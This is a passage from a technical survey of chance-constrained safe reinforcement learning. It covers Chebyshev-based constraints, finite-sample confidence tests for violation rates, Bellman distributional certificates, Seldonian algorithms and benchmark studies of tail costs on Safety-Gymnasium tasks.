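This is the right answer, but the task is an easy test of the Chebyshev condition. A shortest route crosses six tiles. If they are all snow, the route has a cost of 12 with no variance, so it meets the condition. Any shortest route that includes ice reaches a cost of 15 in at least 8% of episodes, so an exact chance constraint would forbid it too. The condition therefore rules out no acceptable shortest route, and the experiment can't show how much reward would be lost in other tasks because the condition is conservative. The task does show an advantage over Markov's inequality,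 which would require an average cost of at most 0.75, when even the route with the lowest average cost averages 9.

In the second environment, EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Each step uses energy in proportion to the square of the torque, random noise disturbs the actions, and the episode ends if the battery runs out. The limit on the probability of the battery running out was 10%. VaR-CPO and CPPO received the energy used at each step as the cost. CPO received a cost of 1 when the battery ran out and 0 otherwise, so its expected-cost constraint was a chance constraint.

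With a battery of 500 units, the untrained robot was already safe, and VaR-CPO was the only method with no violations during training. In a later test with 500 seeds, every run stayed within the 10% limit throughout. An agent that learns from energy use can tell that it is approaching the battery's limit without running out.

The absence of violations also suggests that the condition is conservative. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it keeps the mean three standard deviations below the budget. If energy use were normally distributed, the battery would run out in about 0.1% of episodes, although the designer allowed 10%. CPO with a low enough limit on average energy might also have avoided violations, but the comparison does not include that setting.

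With a battery of 50 units, the untrained robot exceeded the limit, so training had to bring its energy use down. VaR-CPO did this while the robot still moved forward well. With CPO and CPPO, the robot had difficulty earning reward within the safe region. This result supports VaR-CPO more strongly than the large-battery result does, because a method needed more than caution to succeed with the smaller battery.

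Tangri and Calliess also quantify how much noisier the other methods' gradient estimates become when violations and tail episodes are rare. Let $p$ be the violation rate, $f$ the share of episodes with any cost at all, and $N$ the batch size. The relative variance of the estimated gradient is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for an indicator cost, $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR and $1/(fN)$ for the Chebyshev condition. For a robot that always uses some energy, $f$ is 1, so a stricter limit does not make the Chebyshev estimate noisier. If costs are so rare that $f$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the Chebyshev condition loses its advantage over CVaR.

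The argument also requires that extreme costs do not dominate the moments. Suppose episodes normally cost about 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but one in 1,000 costs 1,000. The true standard deviation is then about 32, yet about nine in ten batches of 100 episodes contain no such episode and give an estimate near 10. The Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, but only if the algorithm uses the true variance.

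Careless tuning does not seem to explain CPPO's poor results. For the experiments with Canary, which used 30 seeds and a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO. On IcyLake, now with a budget of 5.5, CPPO still exceeded the budget in 32% to 37% of episodes under all twelve settings. On EcoAnt, its best setting had about twice the permitted violation rate, and a stronger penalty made training unstable and destroyed the reward.

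## How confident one can be that the limit is met

The Chebyshev condition guarantees that a chance constraint is met only if it is computed from the true mean and variance, but in practice the algorithm estimates both from a limited number of episodes. Quantiles, CVaRs and violation rates are also estimated this way. A policy can therefore seem to meet its limit because the sampled episodes happened to go well.

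### Two probabilities and a question of timing

"With high probability" can refer to two things. The tail probability $\varepsilon$ is the share of a policy's episodes that may exceed the budget. The confidence $1-\zeta$ is the probability that the data do not lead to a false conclusion about the policy. Suppose a team claims with 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes exceed the budget, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.05$. If many teams each collected their own data and followed the same procedure, at most about 5% of them would release a policy that exceeds its budget in more than 1% of episodes.

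Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) note in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that people often confuse which of these quantities are random. One of their examples is a neural network that classifies tumours and should have at most a 0.1% probability of labelling a malignant tumour benign. A given network either meets this limit or does not. The training data are random, and therefore so is the network that the algorithm returns.

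A small $\varepsilon$ gives little assurance unless $\zeta$ is also small, because nothing limits the violation rate if the conclusion is wrong. In the team's example, the chance that the first episode after release exceeds the budget could be as high as $0.05 + 0.95 \cdot 0.01 = 5.95\%$.

A guarantee for the finished policy does not cover the episodes in which the agent learned it. Even if every policy used in training had at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cost limit, 20,000 training episodes could include about 1,000 violations. The bounds for CPO and VaR-CPO apply during training, but they are usually too loose to rule out any level of violation.

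### The arithmetic of a clean test

The simplest way to check a finished policy is to run it $n$ times and count violations. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, we can therefore reject every rate for which this probability is below $\zeta$, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - \zeta^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, the upper limit on the violation rate is 2.95%, so a hundred episodes without a violation are good evidence for a rate below about 3%, but not for a rate below 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple version of this formula to surgeons who report operations without complications. With more than 30 patients, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

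| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than lowering the violation rate. Reducing $\zeta$ from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more episodes, while reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

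A test that allows no violations also fails many good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. A longer test can support the same claim while allowing at most one violation in 473 episodes, or three in 773. The same policy passes the 773-episode test 46% of the time. The designer has to choose the number of episodes and the number of violations allowed in advance. If the designer plans 299 episodes but extends the test to 473 whenever there is exactly one violation, a policy with a 1% violation rate will pass 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

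Many of the earlier experiments therefore leave the violation rate quite uncertain. Five violations in 100 episodes give an estimated rate of 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 10%. Pooling several training runs does not test any one policy more thoroughly. If five trained policies each complete 100 episodes without a violation, the average of their violation rates is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, but one of them could still have a rate of almost 3%.

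### Why the best of many candidates needs a new test

This arithmetic holds only if the designer chose the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose 100 candidates each have a violation rate of 1%, just too high to be acceptable, and each is tested on its own 299 episodes. Each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, so a designer who releases a candidate that passed will almost certainly release one that should have failed.

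*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses two policies to explain the problem. If each test wrongly accepts a policy with probability $\zeta$, a search that returns whichever policy passes can be wrong with probability up to $2\zeta$. With $N$ policies, the bound is $N\zeta$.

One remedy is to test each candidate at the stricter level $\zeta/N$. With $N = 100$, this raises the number of clean episodes needed per candidate from 299 to 757. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses this correction when it tests several candidates on held-out data. The correction is practical for a short list, but training a neural network searches through an essentially unlimited number of policies. In that case, the usual remedy is to choose a single policy with one set of data and test it on another. Violation rates measured on training episodes, like those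 for QCPO, therefore cannot replace a final test.

### Bellman distributional certificates

Testing each policy separately also wastes data, because the designer learns little about one policy from episodes of another. In *Bellman distributional certificates* (September 2026), Lu and Yi use the fact that all policies run in the same environment. They estimate the environment's transition probabilities once, then compute an upper limit on the violation probability of any policy the planner might consider.

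The method rounds costs up and the budget down in the earlier table of remaining budgets. In the power-grid test, the table covered 48 steps and allowed a total cost of 196 units of 0.0015 each. The true costs in those steps are therefore at most 0.294, and later costs add at most 0.005, so the total stays below the budget of 0.3.

**Confidence sets.** For each state $s$ and action $a$, the learner draws $n$ next states and records their frequencies $\hat P$. It then keeps every distribution $p$ that is close enough to these frequencies:

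$$\mathcal{C}(s,a) = \big\{p : \mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, p) \le \kappa\big\}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

Here $k$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, every set contains the true distribution.

The order of the arguments in the Kullback–Leibler divergence lets the set include distributions that give some probability to next states that never appeared in the sample. Suppose none of 1,500 draws led to a failure state. A distribution that gives failure a probability $p$ has a divergence of at least $-\ln(1-p)$, so the set allows values of $p$ up to $1 - e^{-\kappa}$. With the grid's 176 states, five actions, $k = 4$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, this limit is 2.1%. The rule of three would give 0.2%. The set's limit is about ten times higher because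 the set has to hold for all 880 pairs of state and action at once, and for several possible next states.

**The pessimistic recursion.** Working backwards from the last step, the method assumes the worst distribution in each set:

$$\bar q_t(s,b) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \bar q_{t+1}(s',\, b - w), \qquad \bar q_{\text{end}}(s,b) = \mathbf{1}\{b < 0\},$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $w$ its rounded cost. Suppose a robot passes two doors, and a collision at either exceeds its budget. If the data show a collision rate of 2% at each door and the sets allow up to 3%, the estimated violation probability is $1 - 0.98^2 = 4.0\%$, but the certificate is $1 - 0.97^2 = 5.9\%$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method rejects the policy until more data narrow the sets.

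The certificate is valid for every policy at once because the sets concern transitions, not policies. At the final step, the pessimistic table equals the true one. If it is at least as high as the true table at step $t+1$, it is also at least as high at step $t$, because the true distribution is among those the method maximises over. This argument works for any policy, including one chosen after seeing the data, so the correction for multiple tests covers only the 880 pairs. A correction for every policy would have to cover far more, because the grid's table has about 1.7 million combinations of state, remaining budget and time, with five possible actions in each.

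The planner then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificate is at least a small margin below $\varepsilon$. If no policy qualifies, the method reports that the problem is unresolved.

### How much data a certificate needs

An accepted policy is safe with confidence $1-\zeta$ whatever the sample size. More data are needed to ensure that the method accepts a policy at all, and that the policy is good. Let $\Delta$ be the tolerated loss of reward and $\rho$ a safety margin. Lu and Yi prove that, for a fixed $k$ and up to logarithmic factors, a total of

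$$|S||A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right)$$

sampled transitions is enough. With confidence $1-\zeta$, the method then returns a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns within $\Delta$ of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at most $\varepsilon - \rho$, plus any error that the planner makes.

The first term comes from learning to earn reward and would be present even without a constraint. The second comes from the safety requirement and grows more slowly with the horizon. When $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first term increases a thousandfold and the second only tenfold. Halving the margin quadruples the second term.

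They also prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For the safety term, they construct an environment where each state has one safe action. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be roughly the number of steps that matter. The safe action fails with probability about $1/(4H)$ per step, and every other action raises that probability by an amount proportional to $\rho/H$. A policy that often picks a wrong action exceeds the limit, so the learner has to identify the safe action in nearly every state. Telling these probabilities apart takes a number of samples proportional to $H/\rho^2$ for every state and action.

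The upper bound shows how the required number of samples grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of that number. The proof requires the certificate to exceed the true rounded violation probability by at most $\rho/4$. With the settings of the grid experiment, where $\rho = 0.0035$, its inequalities require about 10 billion samples for each pair, but the method found acceptable policies with 1,500.

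### What the experiments add

In the grid experiment, the method returned no policy with 1,000 or fewer samples per pair. With 1,500 to 3,500, it returned safe policies that earned 4.452, slightly less than the 4.464 earned by the best available policy. It found the best policy in 8 of 60 trials with 3,750 samples per pair, in 52 with 4,000 and in all 60 with 5,000 (4.4 million transitions in total). All 599 policies it returned met the rounded limit. The guarantee allowed for some failures, so the sets were probably wider than necessary.

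The choice was among only 145 policies, nearly all of them simple rules with thresholds for charging and discharging. With so few candidates, one could also have tested each policy separately at a corrected confidence level. Lu and Yi compare their method with a limit on average cost but not with such tests, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of covering a very large number of policies.

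A smaller artificial task had 256 possible policies, because the agent chose between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states. The difference in reward between using the certificates and using an average limit was larger here than on the grid. With 8 million samples per pair, the certificates led to an average reward of 4.400, within 0.1% of the optimum, compared with 3.908 for the method with an average limit. With 2,000 samples, the certificates produced an answer in 30 of 150 trials. Because of discounting, a failure after step 13 does not count as a violation in this task, so the certificate places no limit on these failures.

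The assumptions restrict the method to small problems for now. It needs finitely many states, a known limit on the number of next states, and a *generative model*, which lets the learner draw a next state for any state and action. A simulator can do this, but nobody can put a real robot into thousands of chosen states, many of them dangerous. The theorem also assumes a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy among those with acceptable certificates. Lu and Yi prove that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard even when nothing is random. Rounding also excludes some acceptable policies, and more data cannot recover them.

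### Validating a policy learned without a model

Lu and Yi have a second method, for randomised policies, that needs no table of transition probabilities. The policy takes the rounded remaining budget and the time as inputs, and is trained by policy gradient on whole episodes, with the violation limit tightened from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon - 2\rho$. They prove that, under further smoothness conditions, training gets close on average to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Such a point may be far from the best policy, and it need not be exactly safe.

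Safety comes from a separate step. The algorithm fixes one candidate, runs it on

$$M = \frac{2\ln(2/\zeta)}{\rho^2}$$

fresh episodes and accepts it only if the measured violation rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it reports no result. With $\rho = 0.0035$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, $M$ is 602,267.

Training on the artificial task used 168 million episodes. The candidate policy was drawn at random from all the policies during training, because the theorem applies to a policy chosen this way. Its measured violation rate was 12.62%. Adding the margin gave 12.79%, which is below the 13% limit, so the policy passed. Its reward was 4.295, compared with 4.404 for the best deterministic policy and 4.510 for the best randomised policy found by numerical search.

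The training method is not yet competitive on this evidence, but the validation step does not depend on it. Validation requires only a fixed policy and fresh, independent episodes, so a designer could apply it to a neural network trained with WCSAC or QCPO without relying on the assumptions in those methods' proofs.

### Seldonian algorithms: no release without a pass

Thomas and his co-authors make this kind of test part of the definition of a learning algorithm. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

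$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \zeta .$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user chooses. If $g$ is the violation probability minus $\varepsilon$, this combines a chance constraint with a confidence level. Their typical algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts, for example a fifth and four fifths.
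2. It uses the smaller part to choose one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test.
3. It uses the larger part to compute an upper confidence limit on $g$ for that candidate.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is at most zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The last option makes the guarantee possible with any amount of data, but it suits only tasks that already have an acceptable policy to fall back on. An algorithm that never finds a solution is also Seldonian, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful.

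The data can come from the existing policy, so the agent need not try dangerous behaviour to learn. To evaluate a new policy on these episodes, the algorithm weights each episode by how much more likely the new policy is than the existing one to choose the same actions. These weights can vary enormously. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten actions, the episode counts 1,024 times. And if the existing policy never took some action, its episodes contain no evidence about what that action does.

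Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and a new policy was acceptable only if it did not increase a measure of low blood sugar. An algorithm without the test often returned policies that increased this measure, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure support an error rate below 1.5%, which is within the usual 5% limit. The constraint applied to the measure's average over days, so it did not limit the share of days with dangerously low blood sugar.

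That algorithm is *quasi-Seldonian*, their term for an algorithm whose confidence limit relies on a reasonable but false assumption. Exact limits often require too much data. In the 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues, an exact limit made no errors in 100,000 trials on a skewed distribution, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The error rate of a limit based on Student's *t*-test approached 5% as the sample grew.

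For rare violations, though, a *t*-test can set the upper limit on the violation rate dangerously low. It adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to the mean, and both are zero after 100 clean episodes, so the limit comes out as 0% when it should be 2.95%. Hoeffding's inequality, an exact method that Thomas and colleagues use for bounded quantities, is too cautious and gives 12%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with it would take 14,979 clean episodes instead of 299. When each episode either passes or fails, the exact calculation from the start of this section is better than both.

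Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound for an algorithm that keeps learning. Over $k$ rounds, the probability of ever releasing a bad policy is at most $k\zeta$, not $2\zeta$ as the original paper stated. A team that releases a new policy every week at 95% confidence has no guarantee left by the end of the year, because $52 \cdot 0.05$ exceeds 1. To keep 95% confidence for the whole year, the weekly test for a 1% limit would need 692 clean episodes instead of 299.

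Later work applies the same design to other settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), for example, uses it for language models.

### Three strengths of guarantee, and a changed environment

Lu and Yi observe that earlier guarantees for chance-constrained learning mostly concern approximations, substitute risk measures or asymptotic behaviour. How useful such a guarantee is depends partly on what happens when the environment changes.

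*Asymptotic* guarantees, such as those of Chow and colleagues, apply only to the policy that training approaches if it continues forever. If the environment changes, convergence has to start again, and the shrinking step sizes in the proofs make this slow. With a step size of $1/k$ in round $k$, the multiplier moves only a ten-thousandth as far in round 10,000 as in round 1 for the same excess cost. Programs that use a constant step size adapt faster, but the proofs don't cover them.

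*Approximate* guarantees depend on a simplification, such as normally distributed costs in the first version of WCSAC, a nearly straight distribution function in QCPO, or the *t*-test above. A change in the environment can invalidate the simplification without any obvious sign. For example, if a floor that was always dry is now sometimes wet, costs may no longer be close to normally distributed. An agent that keeps learning from observed costs can correct for this, but only after it has exceeded its budget more often than permitted.

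*Finite-sample* guarantees, which include certificates, exact Seldonian tests and the plain count of violations, hold with a stated confidence after a stated number of samples. They apply only to the environment that produced the data. Thomas and colleagues warn in their 2015 paper that their guarantees become only approximate if conditions drift. Suppose a robot passes its test on dry floors, where it exceeds the cost limit in 1% of episodes. If a tenth of its later episodes take place on wet floors, where it exceeds the limit half the time, its overall violation rate rises to 5.9%. Small changes in the transition probabilities can matter too, because their effects accumulate over a long episode, as per-step risks do.

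There are partial remedies for drift. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites work by Chandak and others that extends the Seldonian approach to environments that change over time. Bellman certificates also tolerate some drift. The pessimistic recursion covers every distribution in the confidence sets, so an accepted policy remains safe as long as the transitions stay inside those sets. More data shrink the sets and reduce this tolerance. After 1,500 draws without a failure, the grid's sets include failure probabilities of up to 2.1%, but after 20,000 they include only those up to 0.2%. A designer who expects the environment to drift should therefore keep the sets wider than the data require.

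## Whether rare high costs can be controlled without giving up the task

A safety test may reject every policy that training produces, so a strict limit is useful only if some policy can meet it and still do the task. Tetteh and Fleming investigated whether trained policies could do both on Safety-Gymnasium. They call a policy *tail-safe* if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the budget ($\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le d$). The budget was an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs.

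### Five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks

The first experiment covered algorithms that limit only the average cost. One of them, FOCOPS, solves almost the same update problem as CPO by a simpler method. Most rows of the table show averages over three training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
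| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

No row is tail-safe. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

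CPO's average cost of 19 on PointGoal1 is within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes contributes 13.9 of that 19, and the rest average less than 6. The policy would look safe in a benchmark table that listed only mean costs.

The other eight rows are weaker evidence about tails because those algorithms' average costs were already about twice the limit or more. With SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs still averaged 40. Short training may be part of the reason, since each run lasted 1 million steps, a fifth of what McCarthy and colleagues used for ORAC.

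### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, with one seed for each configuration:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether the robot will enter a hazard at any later step. In one variant, the policy maximises reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and minimises the predicted danger everywhere else.
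- **Budget as state** (4 runs) follows Sauté RL, with four settings of the budget and the penalty.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** (12 runs) keeps an ordinary cost critic but sets $\lambda$ from the last ten training episodes. Some runs used their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$, which for ten episodes is simply the highest cost, and others used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- **A quantile critic** (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action. The policy pays a penalty for the highest ones.

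All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, that cost stayed between 200 and 420 with a return near zero. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with $\lambda$ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget.

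Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on cost also discourages the task. That could explain a trade-off between reward and cost, but not policies that neither earn reward nor stay safe. On PointGoal1 the robot starts outside the hazards, which do not move, so a robot that stood still would earn no reward and incur no cost. The trained policies did worse than that, which points to a failure of learning. The results therefore cannot settle whether a policy exists that is both safe and productive.

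The multiplier may have made learning harder. If the measured tail stays over the budget, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the cost term eventually far outweighs the reward.

### Running under a speed limit

The result was the opposite on four of the velocity tasks from the Safe Langevin SAC experiments, which are locomotion tasks with a cost of 1 for each step above the speed limit. For this part of the study, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into a method they call OQ-SAC, which keeps ORAC's optimistic exploration and penalises the average of the four highest of 16 predicted cost quantiles.

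Unlike ORAC, OQ-SAC keeps the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at a value chosen for each task, so it does not increase when the policy exceeds its limit. Tetteh and Fleming chose this after one run on the four-legged Ant, where an adjustable multiplier ended with a return of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 for fixed multipliers.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Worst tenth | WCSAC: return | Worst tenth |
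|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 1,016 | 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 481 | 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on the first three tasks and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. The fifth seed narrowly missed, at 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d.

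The WCSAC columns are not a fair test of that method, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed $\lambda$ at 5 on all four tasks, whereas WCSAC normally adjusts it. They used its Gaussian critic with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On Hopper, the cost of 180 in the worst tenth may only mean that $\lambda = 5$ was too low.

Two comparisons suggest that the tail estimate contributed little. In the first, OQ-SAC penalised the average of all 16 quantiles, and so only the mean cost. It was still tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it earned more reward (1,246 against 877). The second comparison lowered the limit on average cost during training. With a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian had no cost in its worst tenth of episodes and earned rewards of 1,693 and 1,000 respectively. PPO-Lagrangian also succeeded on Hopper with a limit of 5, but failed on HalfCheetah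 with every limit tested.

These were single runs, and they did better than the theory guarantees. The worst tenth is certain to average at most 25 only if the mean is 2.5 or less.

The results may be good because the robot controls its own speed and faces similar conditions in every episode. Once it has learned to run just below the limit, it does so nearly every time, so a limit on the mean and a limit on the tail require almost the same behaviour. In a navigation task, the layout changes every episode, so the same policy can be safe in one episode and spend hundreds of steps in a hazard in the next. The choice of task may therefore matter more to a designer than the choice of risk measure.

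### Safe episodes must be frequent and productive

OQ-SAC failed on navigation, as the other methods did. Across four tasks, the worst tenth of its episodes cost between 204 and 468, and its return never exceeded 4.6. Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast with HalfCheetah by looking at individual episodes. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some of them earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were within budget. They conclude that an agent can control the tail of its cost distribution when it reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return.

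They present this as an observed pattern, not a necessary or sufficient condition, but part of it is necessary. If the ten highest of 100 costs average at most 25, the lowest of those ten is at most 25, and so are the other 90. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes out of 100, and if its average return is high, most of that return must come from those episodes. The pattern describes successful policies, but a designer cannot use it to predict success before training.

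An experiment with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 shows that keeping most episodes within budget does not prevent rare high costs. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116. The 6% that exceeded the budget must have averaged at least 177. The return was −0.4, so the robot was hardly pursuing the goal. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return was 6.8 and the worst tenth averaged 397.

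This looks like an effect of hazard density, but each setting had only one training run, and the penalty $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.06. Even with a single hazard, which a robot can surely drive around, the policy was not tail-safe. The penalty was probably too low for that task, and the experiment did not test a higher one.

The study has other limits, most of which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Most results are based on three seeds. At least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task, but no method did on any navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Each estimate of the tail depends on ten episodes. One episode with a cost of 300 adds 30 to such an estimate, which is enough to make a policy fail. Yet if such episodes occur once in 100, about 37% of tests will contain none.

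### Success on other versions of the tasks

McCarthy and colleagues reached a more hopeful result on two of the same tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They shortened episodes to 400 steps, made each step cover more simulated time, and set the cost budget to 10, or 2.5% of steps, the same proportion as a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35.1, with a cost of 31.0 in its worst quarter of episodes. ORAC, which was trained to limit the cost of the worst quarter, reduced it to 10.0 and still earned a reward of 32.8.

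These figures are for the worst quarter. The average cost in the worst tenth must be between 1 and 2.5 times as high. For SAC-Lagrangian, that is 3.1 to 7.8 times the budget, which is consistent with the 4.6 times that Tetteh and Fleming measured. For ORAC, it is 1.0 to 2.5 times the budget. Judged by the worst tenth, ORAC was almost certainly not tail-safe either, but it removed most of the excess cost and lost only 7% of the reward.

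An average limit performed about equally badly on PointGoal1 in both studies, but their results differ on whether a better method helps. Hazard density cannot explain the difference, because McCarthy and colleagues left the layouts unchanged. They trained for five times as long and let the multiplier adjust, and their longer time steps may also have helped. Both studies used a discount of 0.99, which gives most of the weight to roughly the next 100 steps, or a quarter of the shorter episode and a tenth of the longer one.

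*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer regards as safe, and computes an upper bound on risk from the discrepancy. When the bound is within its limit, the update aims to increase reward; otherwise it only reduces cost. The code uses the square of the discrepancy where the theory requires the discrepancy itself, so the computed bound can be too low. The method also counts every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so it is sensitive to how often violations occur but not to their size.

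The experiments used six seeds, 10 million training steps and a budget of 25. They measured the share of episodes late in training that stayed within budget, and the average return of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1: within budget | Return | PointCircle1: within budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56% | 14.3 | 99% | 41.3 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
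| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

On PointGoal1, SteinGate's safe episodes earned half as much reward as CPO's. On PointCircle1, where the robot runs around a circle and must not cross a boundary, they earned only 2% less. PointGoal1's scattered hazards, which are in a new layout each time, seem to cause the larger gap. Navigation alone doesn't explain it, since both tasks involve navigation.

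EVO's return of 3.7 on PointGoal1 also contrasts with the competitive returns that Gao and colleagues reported for their own method. However, keeping a high share of episodes within budget does not rule out a high average cost in the worst tenth of episodes. If 1.3% of episodes exceed the budget, as with SteinGate on PointGoal1, and each step costs at most 1, the worst tenth could still average about 150 per episode.

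In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained eleven methods on level-2 tasks for 20 million steps with a budget of zero. They report the mean cost and the share of episodes with no cost, which together give lower and upper bounds on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO had no cost in 68% of episodes and a mean cost of 18. The other 32% therefore averaged about 56, so the worst tenth averaged between 56 and 180. The same calculation gives at least 56 for each of the other ten methods, so none of the eleven would be tail-safe with a budget of 25, even after twenty times as much training as in the study by Tetteh and Fleming. On the level-2 Circle task with the Car robot, SB-TRPO's worst tenth averaged at most 2.8, but its reward was 7.5, compared with 13 for the method with the highest reward.

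| Study | Tasks | Budget | Training steps | Evidence about bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | Levels 1 and 2 | 25 | 1 million | Average of the worst tenth |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Level 1, 400 longer steps | 10 | 5 million | Averages of the worst half and quarter |
| Chemingui and colleagues | Level 1 | 25 | 10 million | Share within budget, late in training |
| Wagner and colleagues | Level 2 | 0 | 20 million | Share with no cost, late in training |
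| Jung and colleagues (QCPO) | Modified tasks | 15 | 5 million | Share over budget, during training |

The results for QCPO and its successor TQPO cannot settle the disagreement, because they come from modified tasks and neither study reports the costs of the episodes that exceeded the budget.

Mean costs are also hard to compare across studies, even for the same algorithm and budget. SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah had a mean cost of 7 in Keswani and colleagues' experiments and 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods that these papers report, so it is safest to compare methods within a single study.

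### Why constrained training goes wrong

Feng's (2025) MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, traces violations to the way algorithms update the policy. Each update maximizes reward within what the constraint seems to allow, which moves the policy to the edge of the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to cross it. Such errors are likely because, among updates that seem to be within the limit, those with underestimated costs tend to have the highest estimated reward. Feng's algorithm makes each update more cautious when the risk of a violation is high. Feng reports up to 99% fewer violations than leading methods at comparable task performance.

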